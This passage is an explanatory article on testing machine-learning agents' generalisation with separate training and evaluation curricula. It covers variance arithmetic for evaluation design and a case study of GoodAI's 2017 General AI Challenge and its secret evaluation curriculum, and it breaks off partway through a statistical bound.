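# Testing generalisation with separate training and evaluation curricula

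## What a curriculum is, and why a score on the training curriculum misleads

In machine learning, a curriculum is an ordered sequence of tasks, usually from easy to hard, that a learning program (called an agent) works through. Schools similarly teach children to add before they multiply, and to multiply before they learn algebra. Researchers build curricula mostly because an agent that cannot learn a hard task from scratch may learn it after practising on simpler ones. A curriculum can also be used to test an agent. If the agent learns each new task in a long series faster than the last, it seems to have learned how to learn.

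An agent that scores well on the curriculum it trained on may not have learned to generalise, since an agent that had only memorised those tasks would probably score well too. The obvious remedy is to train on one curriculum and score on another. The evaluator must then decide what counts as a different curriculum and how many are needed.

### Instances, tasks and curricula

A *curriculum* is an ordered series of tasks. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of Quick Chess, which introduces children to chess through a series of smaller games. The first game has a 5×5 board and only pawns. The next adds a king, which the player must keep alive. Later games add more pieces and larger boards, and the last is full chess. Each game, meaning its rules and all the matches those rules allow, is a *task*, and a single match is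 an *instance* of that task.

The same levels appear in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in mazes where some objects give positive rewards and others give negative ones. One maze layout is an instance. The study used three kinds of maze, of increasing difficulty, and each kind is a task for which a random number generator can produce any number of layouts. Zhang and colleagues trained on each kind separately, but an agent that trained on all three, easiest first, would be following a curriculum.

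Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017) define a curriculum formally in *General AI Challenge Round One*, a paper from the Prague company GoodAI. A task T is a probability distribution over instances, so setting a problem means drawing one instance from T. A curriculum is a sequence C = (T₁, …, Tₙ) of tasks of increasing complexity, by whatever measure the designer prefers. One can also treat curricula themselves as draws from a *curriculum distribution*, written D here, which specifies the range of curricula an agent ought to cope with and how likely each one is.

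Definitions of a curriculum vary. Narvekar and colleagues' most general one is a branching graph, since a task can build on several earlier ones, as a university course can have several prerequisites. In continual learning, which studies agents that learn tasks one after another while keeping what they learned before, the tasks are often not ordered by difficulty. The ordered sequence is what matters for evaluation.

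### Three places to make the split

Zhang and colleagues split training from evaluation at the level of instances, training agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and testing them on separate mazes of the same kind. The best agents reached the maximum reward in training whatever the number of mazes, but their rewards on the new mazes differed enormously, and agents with only ten training mazes did badly on all three kinds of maze. In a harsher version, the experimenters flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with probability one half, so that nothing an agent learned there could help it in other mazes. With small training sets, agents still reached nearly the maximum training reward, which they could only have done by memorising the training mazes.

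A split between tasks requires more generalisation. *Avalon* (2022), a benchmark of computer-generated worlds, has sixteen basic tasks and four that require the agent to combine basic ones. In one of its protocols, the agent trains on the sixteen basic tasks and is then evaluated on all twenty, with fifty fixed worlds for each. The agent has therefore practised every component of the four combined tasks before evaluation, but has never had to combine them.

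Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024) give a good example of a split between whole curricula in *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle*. They build many sequences of tasks, optimise a learning method on one group of sequences, and measure it on another. The two groups typically share no tasks, because the aim is to measure the capacity to learn rather than knowledge of particular tasks.

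These splits differ in how much they leave for the agent to work out. On a fresh instance of a known task, the rules are familiar and only the details have changed. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls success of this kind local generalisation, and he doubts that it reveals much about flexibility. On a fresh task the agent must find out the rules as well. On a fresh curriculum it must do so repeatedly, and what it picks up from each task has to help with later tasks that nobody has lined up to suit it. (This assumes that the fresh curriculum contains fresh tasks. A reshuffling of old ones tests only whether the agent depended on their order.)

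### The argument, step by step

Let S(a, C) be the average score of agent a on curriculum C. The evaluator wants to know how the agent does across the whole range of curricula, with likely ones counting for more:

μ(a) = E[S(a, C)], where C is a random draw from D.

In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) define their target in the same way for a fixed set of tasks that can arrive in different orders. They want evaluators to state which orders count and how much weight each one gets.

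The argument for a separate evaluation curriculum applies only when the training curriculum is meant to represent a wider range of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. If the aim is for candidates to know the answers to those particular questions, memorising them counts as success.

A high score on the training curriculum, C₀, may not carry over to other curricula, because the agent was trained on C₀ and so is not independent of it. The agent may have stored the answers, as in the mazes with random rewards. A designer who has studied C₀ may also have written its solutions, or strong hints about them, into the agent before training started. Feyereisl and colleagues concede that the simplest tasks in their own contest could be solved this way.

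Chollet distinguishes between two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not met before, while developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. An agent can look impressive by the system-centric standard even if its developer anticipated every situation it handles. Chollet complains that experimenters can achieve any level of skill at a known task by giving a system enough prior knowledge or enough training data.

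Many training methods use adaptive curricula, which choose the next task based on the agent's performance, so the mix of tasks changes during training. *Evaluation*, a page in the documentation for Syllabus, a software library for curriculum learning, therefore warns that training rewards are a poor measure of performance. It recommends regular tests on uniformly sampled tasks, ideally held out, meaning kept from the agent and its designer until the evaluation.

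Suppose the designer finishes the agent, and someone then draws a new curriculum C₁ from D without regard to C₀ or the agent. The expected value of S(a, C₁) is exactly μ(a). This follows from the definition of μ and holds for any agent, whether it is a neural network or a list of answers. Fitting C₀ raises the agent's expected score on C₁ only as much as it raises the agent's average score across D.

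The guarantee no longer holds once the designer uses the score on C₁ to improve the agent and then tests it on C₁ again, because C₁ has then become part of the training material.

Drawing the evaluation curriculum independently removes the advantage of knowing C₀, but not the advantage of knowing D. A designer who knows that every curriculum in D consists of mazes can build a maze-solver that legitimately achieves a high μ. If D contains only a handful of curricula, an agent could even store the answers to all of them. Chollet would not accept such a score as evidence of intelligence, and he asks for test tasks that the developers did not know. Lee and colleagues partly meet this requirement by excluding tasks that appear in both the training and evaluation curricula. An independent draw could repeat a training task by chance, although this rarely happens if the distribution is large enough.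 So μ measures how well an agent performs across D, and its value as evidence of learning depends on how varied D is.

### Two agents

In an invented example, agent A has stored the answers to every task in the training curriculum and can do little else. Agent B has stored almost nothing but learns reasonably well.

| | Training curriculum | New curriculum | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
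| Agent A (stored answers) | 100% | 5% | 95 points |
| Agent B (learns) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Agent A beats B by 20 points on the training curriculum, but B beats A by 65 on the new one. An evaluator who saw only the training scores would overestimate both agents and pick the wrong one, and measuring those scores more precisely would not help.

The generalisation gap is an agent's score on the material it trained on minus its score on held-out material. The gap shows what went wrong with A, but it is a bad basis for ranking agents, which should be ranked by the middle column instead. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that performs at random on both sets of material has a gap of zero. An Agent C that scored 5% on both curricula would be useless, yet it would have the best gap in the table.

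### Why one new curriculum may not be enough

The 70% and the 5% each come from a single new curriculum, which might have been unusually easy or hard. Independence makes the evaluator right on average over many possible draws, but any one draw can still be far from μ.

Two things make a score vary. Some curricula suit an agent better than others. And the same agent on the same curriculum will do better on some runs than on others, because of random starting conditions and random choices along the way. Suppose an evaluator draws k curricula independently and makes r runs on each. Then the variance of the mean score is

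(between-curriculum variance)/k + (run variance)/(k × r).

The run variance shrinks with every run. The between-curriculum variance shrinks only with new curricula.

Suppose scores vary between curricula with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between runs on one curriculum with a standard deviation of 4. The evaluator can do at most a hundred runs. The standard error, the square root of the variance above, is the typical distance between the measured mean and μ.

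| Curricula (k) | Runs on each (r) | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 + 16 = 116 | 10.8 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 + 0.16 = 100.16 | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 1 | 50 + 8 = 58 | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 + 0.16 = 10.16 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 | 1.1 points |

Ninety-nine extra runs on the same curriculum reduce the error from 10.8 points to 10.0. Running two curricula once each gives a smaller error than running one curriculum a hundred times. The evaluator with the hundred runs also has no way of noticing the problem. The runs differ from one another by about 4 points, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of 4/√100, or 0.4 points, when the true figure is 25 times as large. Li and colleagues write that "repeating a single order estimates only the first component", which is the variation between training runs.

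Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for tests of language models, with questions in place of curricula. Asking a model the same question many times helps until the variation between its answers is small compared with the variation between questions, and after that it helps very little. Miller also warns about groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading test, allowing for the groups made the standard error three times as large. Tasks from one curriculum also form a group, so even a thousand of them are a sample of only one curriculum.

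New curricula may be expensive because someone has to design them, while another run needs only computing time. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per curriculum that minimises the variance is the run standard deviation divided by the between-curriculum standard deviation, multiplied by the square root of the ratio of a curriculum's cost to a run's cost. If the ratio of standard deviations is 0.4 and a new curriculum costs as much as a hundred runs, this gives 0.4 × 10, or four runs per curriculum, and most of the budget should still go to curricula.

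Testing two agents on the same evaluation curricula and averaging the differences in their scores makes the comparison more precise without requiring more runs. A hard curriculum tends to lower both scores, so taking the difference cancels some of its effect. With ten curricula and ten runs on each, the standard error of the difference between two agents is about 4.5 points if each agent has a separate set of curricula. It falls to about 3.2 if they share the same set and the correlation between their average scores on each curriculum is 0.5. Agents A and B don't need shared curricula because the 65-point difference between them is far larger than either standard error, but agents 3 points apart would.

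Most of the evidence on whether a standard deviation of 10 points is realistic comes from continual learning experiments that keep the tasks and change their order. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, ran three methods on ten tasks in three orders. One method, elastic weight consolidation, scored 0.66 in the standard order and 0.46 in another, with the same settings throughout. The ranking of the three methods did not change. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) tried fifty random orders in each of several domains and found that final performance varied by 2% to 22%, depending on the method and the domain.

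Differences like these could come partly from run variation, so a careful experiment has to measure both. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, trained on each set of tasks three times, twice in the same order with different random seeds and once in a new order. The repeat in the same order shows how much scores vary by chance alone. Li and colleagues ran all 24 possible orders of four traffic-forecasting tasks, with four algorithms and three repeats, for a total of 288 runs. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation on two of their measures. (In the invented example, curricula account for 100/116, or 86%, of the variance of a single run.) But at least nine-tenths of the order effect in the traffic study came from which task went first, because one task had too little data to be learned from scratch. After the first task, order mattered about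 as much as chance did. In one case, the ranking of the four algorithms was exactly reversed between two orders that differed only in their last two tasks, and the cause was run variation on the first task, which both orders shared.

So 10 points is plausible but not always typical. In one example from *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an image classifier on all 90 ways of dividing six classes into three successive tasks. The easiest and hardest sequences were up to 20 points apart. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, as the paper reports, their standard deviation is about 4 points. All these experiments hold the tasks fixed, whereas a curriculum distribution that includes different tasks has more ways to vary.

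Lai and colleagues also report that the usual practice in their field is to average over three to five random sequences, and they call the resulting mean biased. This seems to be the wrong diagnosis. Uniform random draws give the right mean on average, whether there are three or three thousand. What three draws have is a large variance, and so they sometimes come out too high and sometimes too low, which is what Lai and colleagues observed when they looked at several models. (The reported spread really is biased. The standard formula, as they give it, divides by three where it should divide by two, which makes the variance a third too small on average.)

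Testing on more curricula reduces variance but not bias. If we test Agent A on ten curricula that its designer had already seen and stored, it will score 100% on every one. The scores will not vary, but each will be about 95 points too high.

*Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023) comes close to meeting both requirements. It divides the tasks into two separate pools, builds training sequences of twenty tasks from one, and scores on 1,024 sequences from the other. With the standard deviations above, 1,024 independent curricula would leave an error of about a third of a point. The real error is probably larger, because all the evaluation sequences use the same pool of held-out tasks, and that pool is itself a single sample.

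### A second draw or a different distribution

So far the training and evaluation curricula have both come from D, but evaluators often train on one kind of material and deliberately test on another. Kirk and colleagues separate three cases in reinforcement learning. The test environment may be the training environment itself, a new draw from the same distribution, or a draw from a different one. *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2023) notes that most work on learning to learn assumes that training and evaluation share a distribution, and that researchers can relax this assumption so long as the two still share some key features.

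Testing on a different distribution is easy to confuse with testing on new instances from the same one. *Avalon* holds back four of its twenty tasks because they combine the other sixteen, rather than at random, so an agent trained on the sixteen basic tasks faces a different distribution on those four. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) goes further. Its model trains on artificial episodes, some with randomly invented rules for labelling images and others with distorted images, and then stops changing. It is tested on a separate stream of data, whose classes and visual styles need not have appeared in training. For chest X-rays, the experimenters lacked the data to do this and could only make sure that no training image reappeared in the stream, which is a split between instances.

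A test on a different distribution can be more useful if the agent will work in conditions that its training did not cover, but a poor score is harder to interpret. The agent may have fitted its training curriculum too closely, it may have learned D well and met something outside it, or the new curricula may simply be harder. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs both tests. Suppose Agent B, which scored 80% on the training curriculum and 70% on a fresh draw from D, scores 50% on curricula from a different distribution. Leaving sampling error aside, 10 of the 30 lost points come from the move to a fresh draw and 20 from the change of distribution, a split the evaluator could not make without the fresh draw.

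All of this assumes that somebody can specify the distribution D, but usually nobody has written it down. GoodAI argued in 2017 that both curricula should come from such a distribution, but published only one sample from it.

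## The General AI Challenge of 2017: a secret evaluation curriculum

That one published sample was the set of practice tasks for the General AI Challenge, a prize contest that GoodAI launched in February 2017. Contestants had six months to build an agent and train it on the public tasks. GoodAI then ran the trained agents on a second curriculum that no contestant had seen.

On the opening day, GoodAI's founder, Marek Rosa, wrote in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched* (2017) that the round was about how efficiently an agent learns tasks it has never encountered, rather than how good it is at a particular task, such as getting the highest score in a game. GoodAI called this learning ability *gradual learning*, meaning that the agent reuses what it learned earlier to learn new tasks faster, without losing its old skills.

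### What the agent sees

The contest ran on a modified version of CommAI-env, a testing platform from Facebook's AI researchers. Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) describe the original design in *CommAI*. At every time step, the agent receives one bit and sends one bit. The researchers wanted the agent to learn to handle different kinds of input by itself, so that nobody would need to reprogram it for each new use.

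GoodAI widened the channel from a bit to a byte. At every step the environment sends the agent one byte of data and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sends one byte back. Since a byte can stand for a character, people can read the exchange. José Hernández-Orallo, an adviser to the contest, thought this bare interface was a wise choice. In *A blogpost about how the General AI Challenge is different from other AI challenges*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) pointed out that two identical tasks can look different to an agent if the walls have different textures, which makes it hard to tell how much the agent has carried over from one task to another. He also noticed that the agent's inputs and outputs share an alphabet, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. An agent can therefore use "copy the input" as a building block for more complicated answers.

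The agent gets no signal when an instance or task ends. A reply that just earned +1 may start to earn −1, and the agent has to work out whether it made a mistake or the rules changed. It also cannot ask to return to an earlier task for more practice.

The public curriculum had two groups of tasks. The harder *mini-tasks* come from Baroni and colleagues. The environment describes a pattern of letters, then asks the agent either to check a string against the pattern or to produce a string that fits. For example, the right answer to "description: AB or CD; verify: ABAB" is "true". Patterns with a single block of letters come first, and later ones add "or", "and" and "not". The letters change between instances of the same task, for example from AB to LK. An agent therefore gains very little from memorising particular patterns, but it can reuse the meaning of "or" once it has learned it.

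Feyereisl and colleagues judged the mini-tasks simple for an educated human but tremendously complex for an agent that starts with no knowledge and seldom gets a reward. So they broke the mini-tasks down into skills and wrote an easier *micro-task* for each one. In the simplest, the agent has to reply with one particular character, chosen at random at the start. Frank Buss, a programmer who commented on Rosa's post, still failed when he tried it by hand, and only saw the rule when he read the code. Even an agent that knew the form of the rule, but not the character, would need about 128 guesses on average to find the right one among the 256 possible bytes, and an agent that didn't know the form would have many more possibilities to search.

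### Defining gradual learning and forgetting

Feyereisl and colleagues treat each instance as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an environment in which the agent sees only part of the state and the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. The agent's goal in such a model is usually to collect as much reward as possible, but in the contest it was to reach an acceptable standard quickly and move on.

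Write ρ(a, T) for the number of steps that agent a needs to pass task T, and a₁₂ for the same agent after it has learned tasks T₁ and T₂. The agent shows gradual learning on a third task if

ρ(a₁₂, T₃) < ρ(a, T₃).

The agent meets the condition if its experienced copy learns T₃ in fewer steps than its inexperienced copy, for example 4,000 rather than 10,000. Feyereisl and colleagues concede that this doesn't ensure that gradual learning has occurred, but they take it as sufficient evidence of improvement.

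The agent avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones, if

ρ(a₁₂₃, T₂) ≤ c × ρ(a₁₂, T₂).

Suppose the agent needs 500 steps to pass T₂ again just after learning it, and 800 steps once it has also learned T₃. With c = 2 the agent meets the condition, because 800 is less than 2 × 500. But c is defined only as "some constant of the agent", and any agent that eventually passes T₂ again meets the condition if c is large enough. The inequality is therefore a weak test unless c is fixed in advance.

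### How the scoring worked

Two short algorithms define the score. One runs a single instance, in which the environment and the agent exchange bytes. A counter goes up by one with each positive reward and resets to zero with each negative one. The instance ends when the counter reaches a required number or the agent reaches a *hard limit* on steps. To pass, the agent must solve the instance within an earlier *soft limit*. If it solves the instance between the two limits, the attempt counts as a failure, but the extra time to explore may help the agent on the next instance.

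In the code that GoodAI published for the General AI Challenge, micro-tasks require ten correct answers in a row by default. Once an instance has given the agent enough information to work out the rule, the agent has fifty questions to achieve this. This separates learners from guessers well. An agent that guesses between two possible answers will succeed about 2% of the time, while an agent that is right nine times in ten will succeed about 98% of the time.

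The other algorithm runs the whole curriculum. It draws and runs instances of the first task one at a time until the agent has succeeded on a set number in a row, then moves on to the next task. The score is the total number of steps, including those spent on failed instances. The agent with the fewest steps wins, provided it finishes the curriculum within 24 hours on GoodAI's hardware.

An agent can't skip a task under this procedure. If it never passes the first one, it stays there until the 24 hours run out.

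Steps also differ from computing time. An agent can compute for any length of time between bytes without adding to its score, so only the 24-hour limit penalises slow computation. This probably mattered to some entrants, such as the finalist Susumu Katayama, who built his agent around a system that searches for programs to fit examples. The outline of his talk on the contest, *MagicHaskeller-based Incrementally Learning Agent* (Katayama, 2018), describes his general approach as artificial intelligence that is as general as possible, with efficiency disregarded.

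A bigger weakness is that the total number of steps doesn't measure gradual learning as the paper defines it. For example, agent X might need 1,000 steps for every task and reuse nothing. Agent Y might need 6,000 steps for the first task, but reuse what it learns to halve the number each time, to 3,000, then 1,500, and so on. On a curriculum of ten tasks, X takes 10,000 steps and Y takes nearly 12,000, so X wins, although only Y has shown any gradual learning. With twelve tasks, Y wins by about three steps.

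GoodAI would presumably answer that X can't exist, because the later tasks are too hard for an agent that starts each one from scratch. GoodAI put micro-tasks before mini-tasks for this reason, and it may well be right. But then the contest depends on the right tasks being hard enough, and the scoring rule can't guarantee that. GoodAI did run some additional tests for gradual learning, and the jury for a second prize saw the results.

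### What "Validation Curricula" claims

The paper's case for a separate evaluation curriculum is a single paragraph headed "Validation Curricula". It begins with the claim that an agent trained on a single curriculum cannot be effectively evaluated on tasks from that curriculum, so a different one is necessary. This is correct when the aim is to measure generalisation, for the reasons already given.

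Feyereisl and colleagues then say that the curricula appropriate for a gradually learning agent form a distribution, and that both the training and evaluation curricula should be drawn from it. This is a stronger claim than saying the two should differ, since a different curriculum could be one that nobody could expect the agent to handle. Drawing both from the same distribution sets a definite standard for what contestants' agents should be good at. However, the paper never specifies the distribution. The phrase "appropriate for a gradually learning agent" describes what its members have in common, but not how to generate one or how likely each should be.

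The paper rightly counts the public micro-tasks and mini-tasks together as one sample from this distribution, since the same people designed all the tasks to build on one another. It admits that estimating the distribution from a single sample "might be too difficult", so contestants might need to create their own curricula.

The instructions with the code also warned contestants that they might need to design their own tasks, and suggested the simpler public ones as a starting point. This is sensible advice, and training on such tasks would probably make an agent more flexible. But contestants have to design them from their own idea of the task distribution, which may be quite unlike GoodAI's.

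The paragraph ends by pointing to example final tasks from alternative curricula. Judging by Buss's comments, these included calculating formulas and answering questions about a simple world of blocks. Buss doubted that micro-tasks could teach such things, and asked GoodAI for a set that would. Martin Poliak, one of the paper's authors, replied that GoodAI had no curricula leading to those example tasks. He agreed that developing the right curriculum was "half of the problem" and took a lot of time. Three weeks into the contest, GoodAI had therefore published one complete curriculum and only a few example final tasks for others.

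### How GoodAI made the secret curriculum

Secret evaluation tasks were already part of the plan for CommAI-env. Baroni and colleagues wanted to measure progress without separate training and test phases, because a useful agent should keep learning throughout. The documentation for CommAI-env also announced a future competition on tasks that would differ from the development set. These tasks might use another language, introduce new objects and places, or require new combinations of skills. The two aims are compatible because an agent can keep learning during its evaluation, as GoodAI's contestants did, while facing tasks that its designer has never seen.

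GoodAI hoped that hidden tasks would defeat hard-coded solutions to the public ones. According to *Gradual learning*, the company's page on the round, the team designed the evaluation curriculum by "modifying and extending the public curriculum". In the notation of the previous section, the evaluation curriculum C₁ was an altered version of the training curriculum C₀ rather than a second draw from the distribution D.

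Because C₁ was not drawn independently, the expected score on it is no longer guaranteed to equal the agent's average over D, and could be higher or lower. An agent that had closely fitted the public curriculum would have had an advantage on secret tasks that resembled the public ones, which it wouldn't have on a fresh curriculum. Scores would have been lower than on a typical draw where GoodAI changed tasks specifically to make such agents fail, or extended the curriculum with harder ones.

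The secrecy was still useful because it stopped contestants from tuning their agents on the evaluation tasks. Every agent also faced the same tasks, so the comparison between agents was fair for that curriculum. GoodAI measured how well each agent coped with changes to a curriculum it knew. This is a form of generalisation, but a narrower one than the paper calls for.

GoodAI seems to have had little choice in 2017. Drawing a curriculum at random requires a program that generates curricula, or at least a large stock of them. GoodAI had neither, and writing even one curriculum had taken a lot of work.

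### Eight agents, none of which finished

Over 500 people from 56 countries registered, according to Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*. GoodAI received thirteen submissions, of which eight were working agents. (The rest competed only for the "best idea" prize, which didn't require one.)

None of the eight completed the evaluation curriculum, and the best completed nearly 25% of the tasks. GoodAI therefore awarded no quantitative prize. The winner would have received $15,000. The jury for the best idea chose no winner either, but GoodAI split that category's $7,000 second prize among four finalists to encourage them.

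Agents had to pass each task before moving to the next, so the best agent's 25% presumably means that it passed roughly the first quarter of the tasks and then got stuck. It did not attempt every task and solve a quarter of them. No agent reached the later tasks, so the contest produced no evidence about how agents would have done on them. Those tasks were supposed to depend most on earlier learning, so the contest provided the least evidence about the ability it was designed to measure.

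The evaluation probably picked up some real difference between the agents rather than just noise. Before looking at the agents' results, some of the GoodAI team scored the written descriptions in all thirteen submissions. The four best descriptions all came from people who had also submitted agents, and those four agents did better than the other four. If the descriptions had nothing to do with performance, the chance of picking exactly the top four out of eight would be 1 in 70. The difference might have been gradual learning, but it might equally have been the general competence of the people who built the agents.

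### The scrambler

One of GoodAI's modifications was a *scrambler*, designed to encourage general solutions. The original CommAI-env has a scrambled mode that replaces each word with a random made-up word, so that a person trying the tasks can't rely on knowing English. GoodAI's scrambler probably did something similar, since the company later suggested using it when testing people, to remove many of their biases.

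GoodAI ran the agents with and without the scrambler and reported that the scrambler made the evaluation significantly more difficult. If the scrambler only swapped symbols and kept the length and structure of the messages, a drop in an agent's score would show how much the agent depended on already knowing the symbols. An agent with no expectations about any symbol, which would treat "true" no differently from "qzxv", should do equally well on average in both versions, because only the labels differ.

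It would not show where that knowledge came from. A designer may have written it in, which is the thing GoodAI wanted to prevent. But the agent may also have learned it from the public curriculum. An agent that has worked out from thousands of examples that "verify" introduces a string to check has done exactly what the contest asked, and the scrambler takes that knowledge away along with the designer's hints. What remains useful is knowledge that doesn't depend on particular symbols, such as the habit of looking for a separator between the question and the answer. (If the scrambler used the same substitutions throughout the evaluation, the agent could also learn the new labels on early tasks and use them on later ones.)

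Scrambling the public curriculum too, with new substitutions on every training run, would make the comparison cleaner. Agents would then gain nothing by relying on fixed labels, so any remaining drop in performance on the evaluation curriculum would have to have another cause.

### Poor generalisation or hard tasks?

The low scores of eight agents don't establish that they learned the public curriculum and then failed to generalise. An agent that could not learn the public tasks would also have scored badly, and the change of curriculum would not have been the cause.

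Running the same agents on the public curriculum under the same time limit would have shown whether there was a generalisation gap. GoodAI could also have tested whether the secret tasks were simply harder by giving both curricula to people, or to agents trained on neither.

According to GoodAI, the main problem was difficulty. Some submissions spent all 24 hours on the first task. The agents' interface allowed 256 different characters, which GoodAI said caused contestants unnecessary technical difficulties. Some early tasks also moved on to a new instance sooner than contestants would have liked, which made it harder to learn from any one instance.

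People also found the public tasks hard. Poliak reported in March 2017 that some of GoodAI's human testers had not got through the initial tasks, although every task had been solved by somebody. He said the advanced tasks were easier for people because of their biases. Anyone who reads English, for example, has a head start on a task that contains the word "or". For an agent without such biases, the advanced tasks are more like the initial ones. Nobody wrote a program that solved all the tasks, as Buss had predicted.

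An agent that spends 24 hours on the first task provides very little evidence about whether it can carry knowledge from one task to the next, because it never reaches a second one. However, if it could pass the first task of the public curriculum but got stuck on the first task of the secret one, that would be strong evidence of overfitting, or at least of dependence on the unscrambled symbols. The best agent passed several tasks, so poor generalisation is a more plausible explanation of where it stopped, but a sudden jump in difficulty would produce the same result.

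### Measuring complexity, as a step towards generating curricula

Sampling properly from D would require a way to produce many curricula. In 2016, Rosa and Feyereisl, in *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, described generating tasks, assessing their complexity and ordering them as central problems for any curriculum-based approach. They suspected that complexity would be especially hard to judge in a text-only setting like CommAI-env. A visual world, by contrast, has a natural progression from simple patterns to complicated ones.

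The contest paper proposes a measure called *statistical complexity*, which comes from a branch of physics called computational mechanics. Roughly speaking, it is the amount of information about the past that you need to keep in order to predict a process as well as possible. To calculate it, sort all possible histories into groups, putting two histories together if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. Each group is a *causal state*. If the process spends a share pᵢ of its time in state i, its statistical complexity in bits is

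H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

To predict the next letter in the repeating sequence ABABAB, you only need to remember whether the last letter was A or B. This gives two states with equal shares, so H = 1 bit. A repeating pattern of eight different letters has eight states and a complexity of 3 bits. A series of fair coin tosses has a complexity of zero, because past tosses don't help you predict the next one, so all histories belong to one state. The measure therefore reflects structure and not pure randomness, which is what a curriculum designer would want.

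A task is more complicated than a sequence, because what the environment sends depends on what the agent does. Feyereisl and colleagues therefore use an extended version, the *ε-transducer*, whose states group joint histories of inputs and outputs. The complexity also depends on the agent's behaviour, so they take the highest value over all possible behaviours. This is at most log₂ of the number of states.

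Feyereisl and colleagues suggest two uses for it. One is to check that the tasks in a curriculum get more complex. The other is to compare the diagrams of two tasks, with states as points and transitions as arrows, and look for matching parts, which represent structure that an agent could learn in one task and reuse in the other. They draw such diagrams for the first two micro-tasks and find apparent overlaps. With both tools, a program might eventually generate tasks, order them and reject any curriculum whose tasks have too little in common. They leave the calculations for future work.

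This measure probably wouldn't put tasks in the right order for a learner. Suppose an agent has to type a fixed eight-byte password and gets a reward only at the end. The environment needs to track how many bytes have been right so far, which takes eight states, or at most 3 bits, so the task is very simple by this measure. But an agent with no hints would have to guess among 256⁸ possible passwords, about 18 billion billion.

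The measure can also rise without the rule becoming harder to find. In the contest, an instance ends after a certain number of correct answers in a row, so the environment's state includes the current count. Requiring 1,000 in a row instead of 10 would multiply the number of states by about a hundred and raise the upper limit on complexity by about 6.6 bits, but the agent would still have to discover the same rule.

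These problems arise because the measure describes the environment without reference to any agent. Feyereisl and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one when comparing curricula, because the result doesn't depend on which agent is tested. But how hard a task is to learn depends on what the learner already knows. Even a perfect measure of difficulty wouldn't fully define D, because someone would still have to decide how likely each curriculum should be.

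### The lessons, and the round that never came

Most of the lessons GoodAI published concerned the practical problems. It planned to limit the interface to printable characters, let instances run for longer, and stop agents early if they had not reached a certain task within a given time. It was considering a leaderboard with automatic evaluation to keep contestants motivated, and another round of tests on people, this time with the scrambler. Future programming rounds would have no "best idea" prize, because the jury had found it hard to judge proposals on limited information.

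None of these lessons is about how the evaluation curriculum relates to the training curriculum. If the leaderboard had used the secret tasks, it might even have made matters worse, because contestants could have tuned their agents to those tasks.

GoodAI promised a second gradual-learning round in 2018. During the contest, a staff member had said that the evaluation tasks would be published after the evaluation, but GoodAI now released only those that at least one agent had solved. It kept the rest secret for reuse in the new round. Reusing them would save effort and was reasonably safe, since contestants had never seen them. But the second evaluation would then have largely continued the first, and would have been no closer to using an independent sample of tasks.

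The round appears never to have taken place. GoodAI's *Round results* lists only one other round, from January to May 2018, in which GoodAI asked for written proposals on how to avoid a dangerous race to develop AI. The company's current summary, *General AI Challenge*, likewise describes a contest "comprised of two rounds", one on gradual learning and one on the AI race. GoodAI kept working on agents that reuse what they have learned, and in December 2019 it published a design for them, called Badger, as reported in VentureBeat's *GoodAI aims to fund research on fundamental AI challenge*.

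## What one curriculum can reveal about the distribution it came from

Contestants in the General AI Challenge had one public curriculum from which to infer what others might look like. Feyereisl and colleagues suspected that this might be too hard. An evaluator who tests an agent on a single new curriculum has much the same problem, because one curriculum alone provides almost no information about the rest of the distribution. An evaluator who makes assumptions can infer quite a lot from it, but much of the answer then comes from those assumptions.

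### One score gives no estimate of spread

Suppose Agent B, from the earlier invented example, scores 70% on one curriculum drawn from D. The usual estimate of the variance between k curricula is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1),

where the xᵢ are the scores and x̄ is their mean. With k = 1, the only score is also the mean, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

B's score on one curriculum can't determine μ, its average over the distribution D, whatever formula is used. B might score 70% on every curriculum in D, so that μ is 70%, or it might score 70% on half of them and 0% on the rest, so that μ is 35%. A single score of 70% is unsurprising either way. Running more instances, or repeating the run a thousand times, would only measure B's score on this curriculum more precisely. Testing B on new curricula would distinguish the two cases, because if B fails on half of all curricula, it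 has only a 1 in 32 chance of scoring 70% on five in a row.

A second curriculum makes it possible to estimate the spread of scores across curricula, but only imprecisely. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two curricula, from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

### The margin without assumptions

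Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the evaluator draws curricula independently. The probability that the mean of k scores misses μ by t or more is then at most

2 exp(−2kt²).

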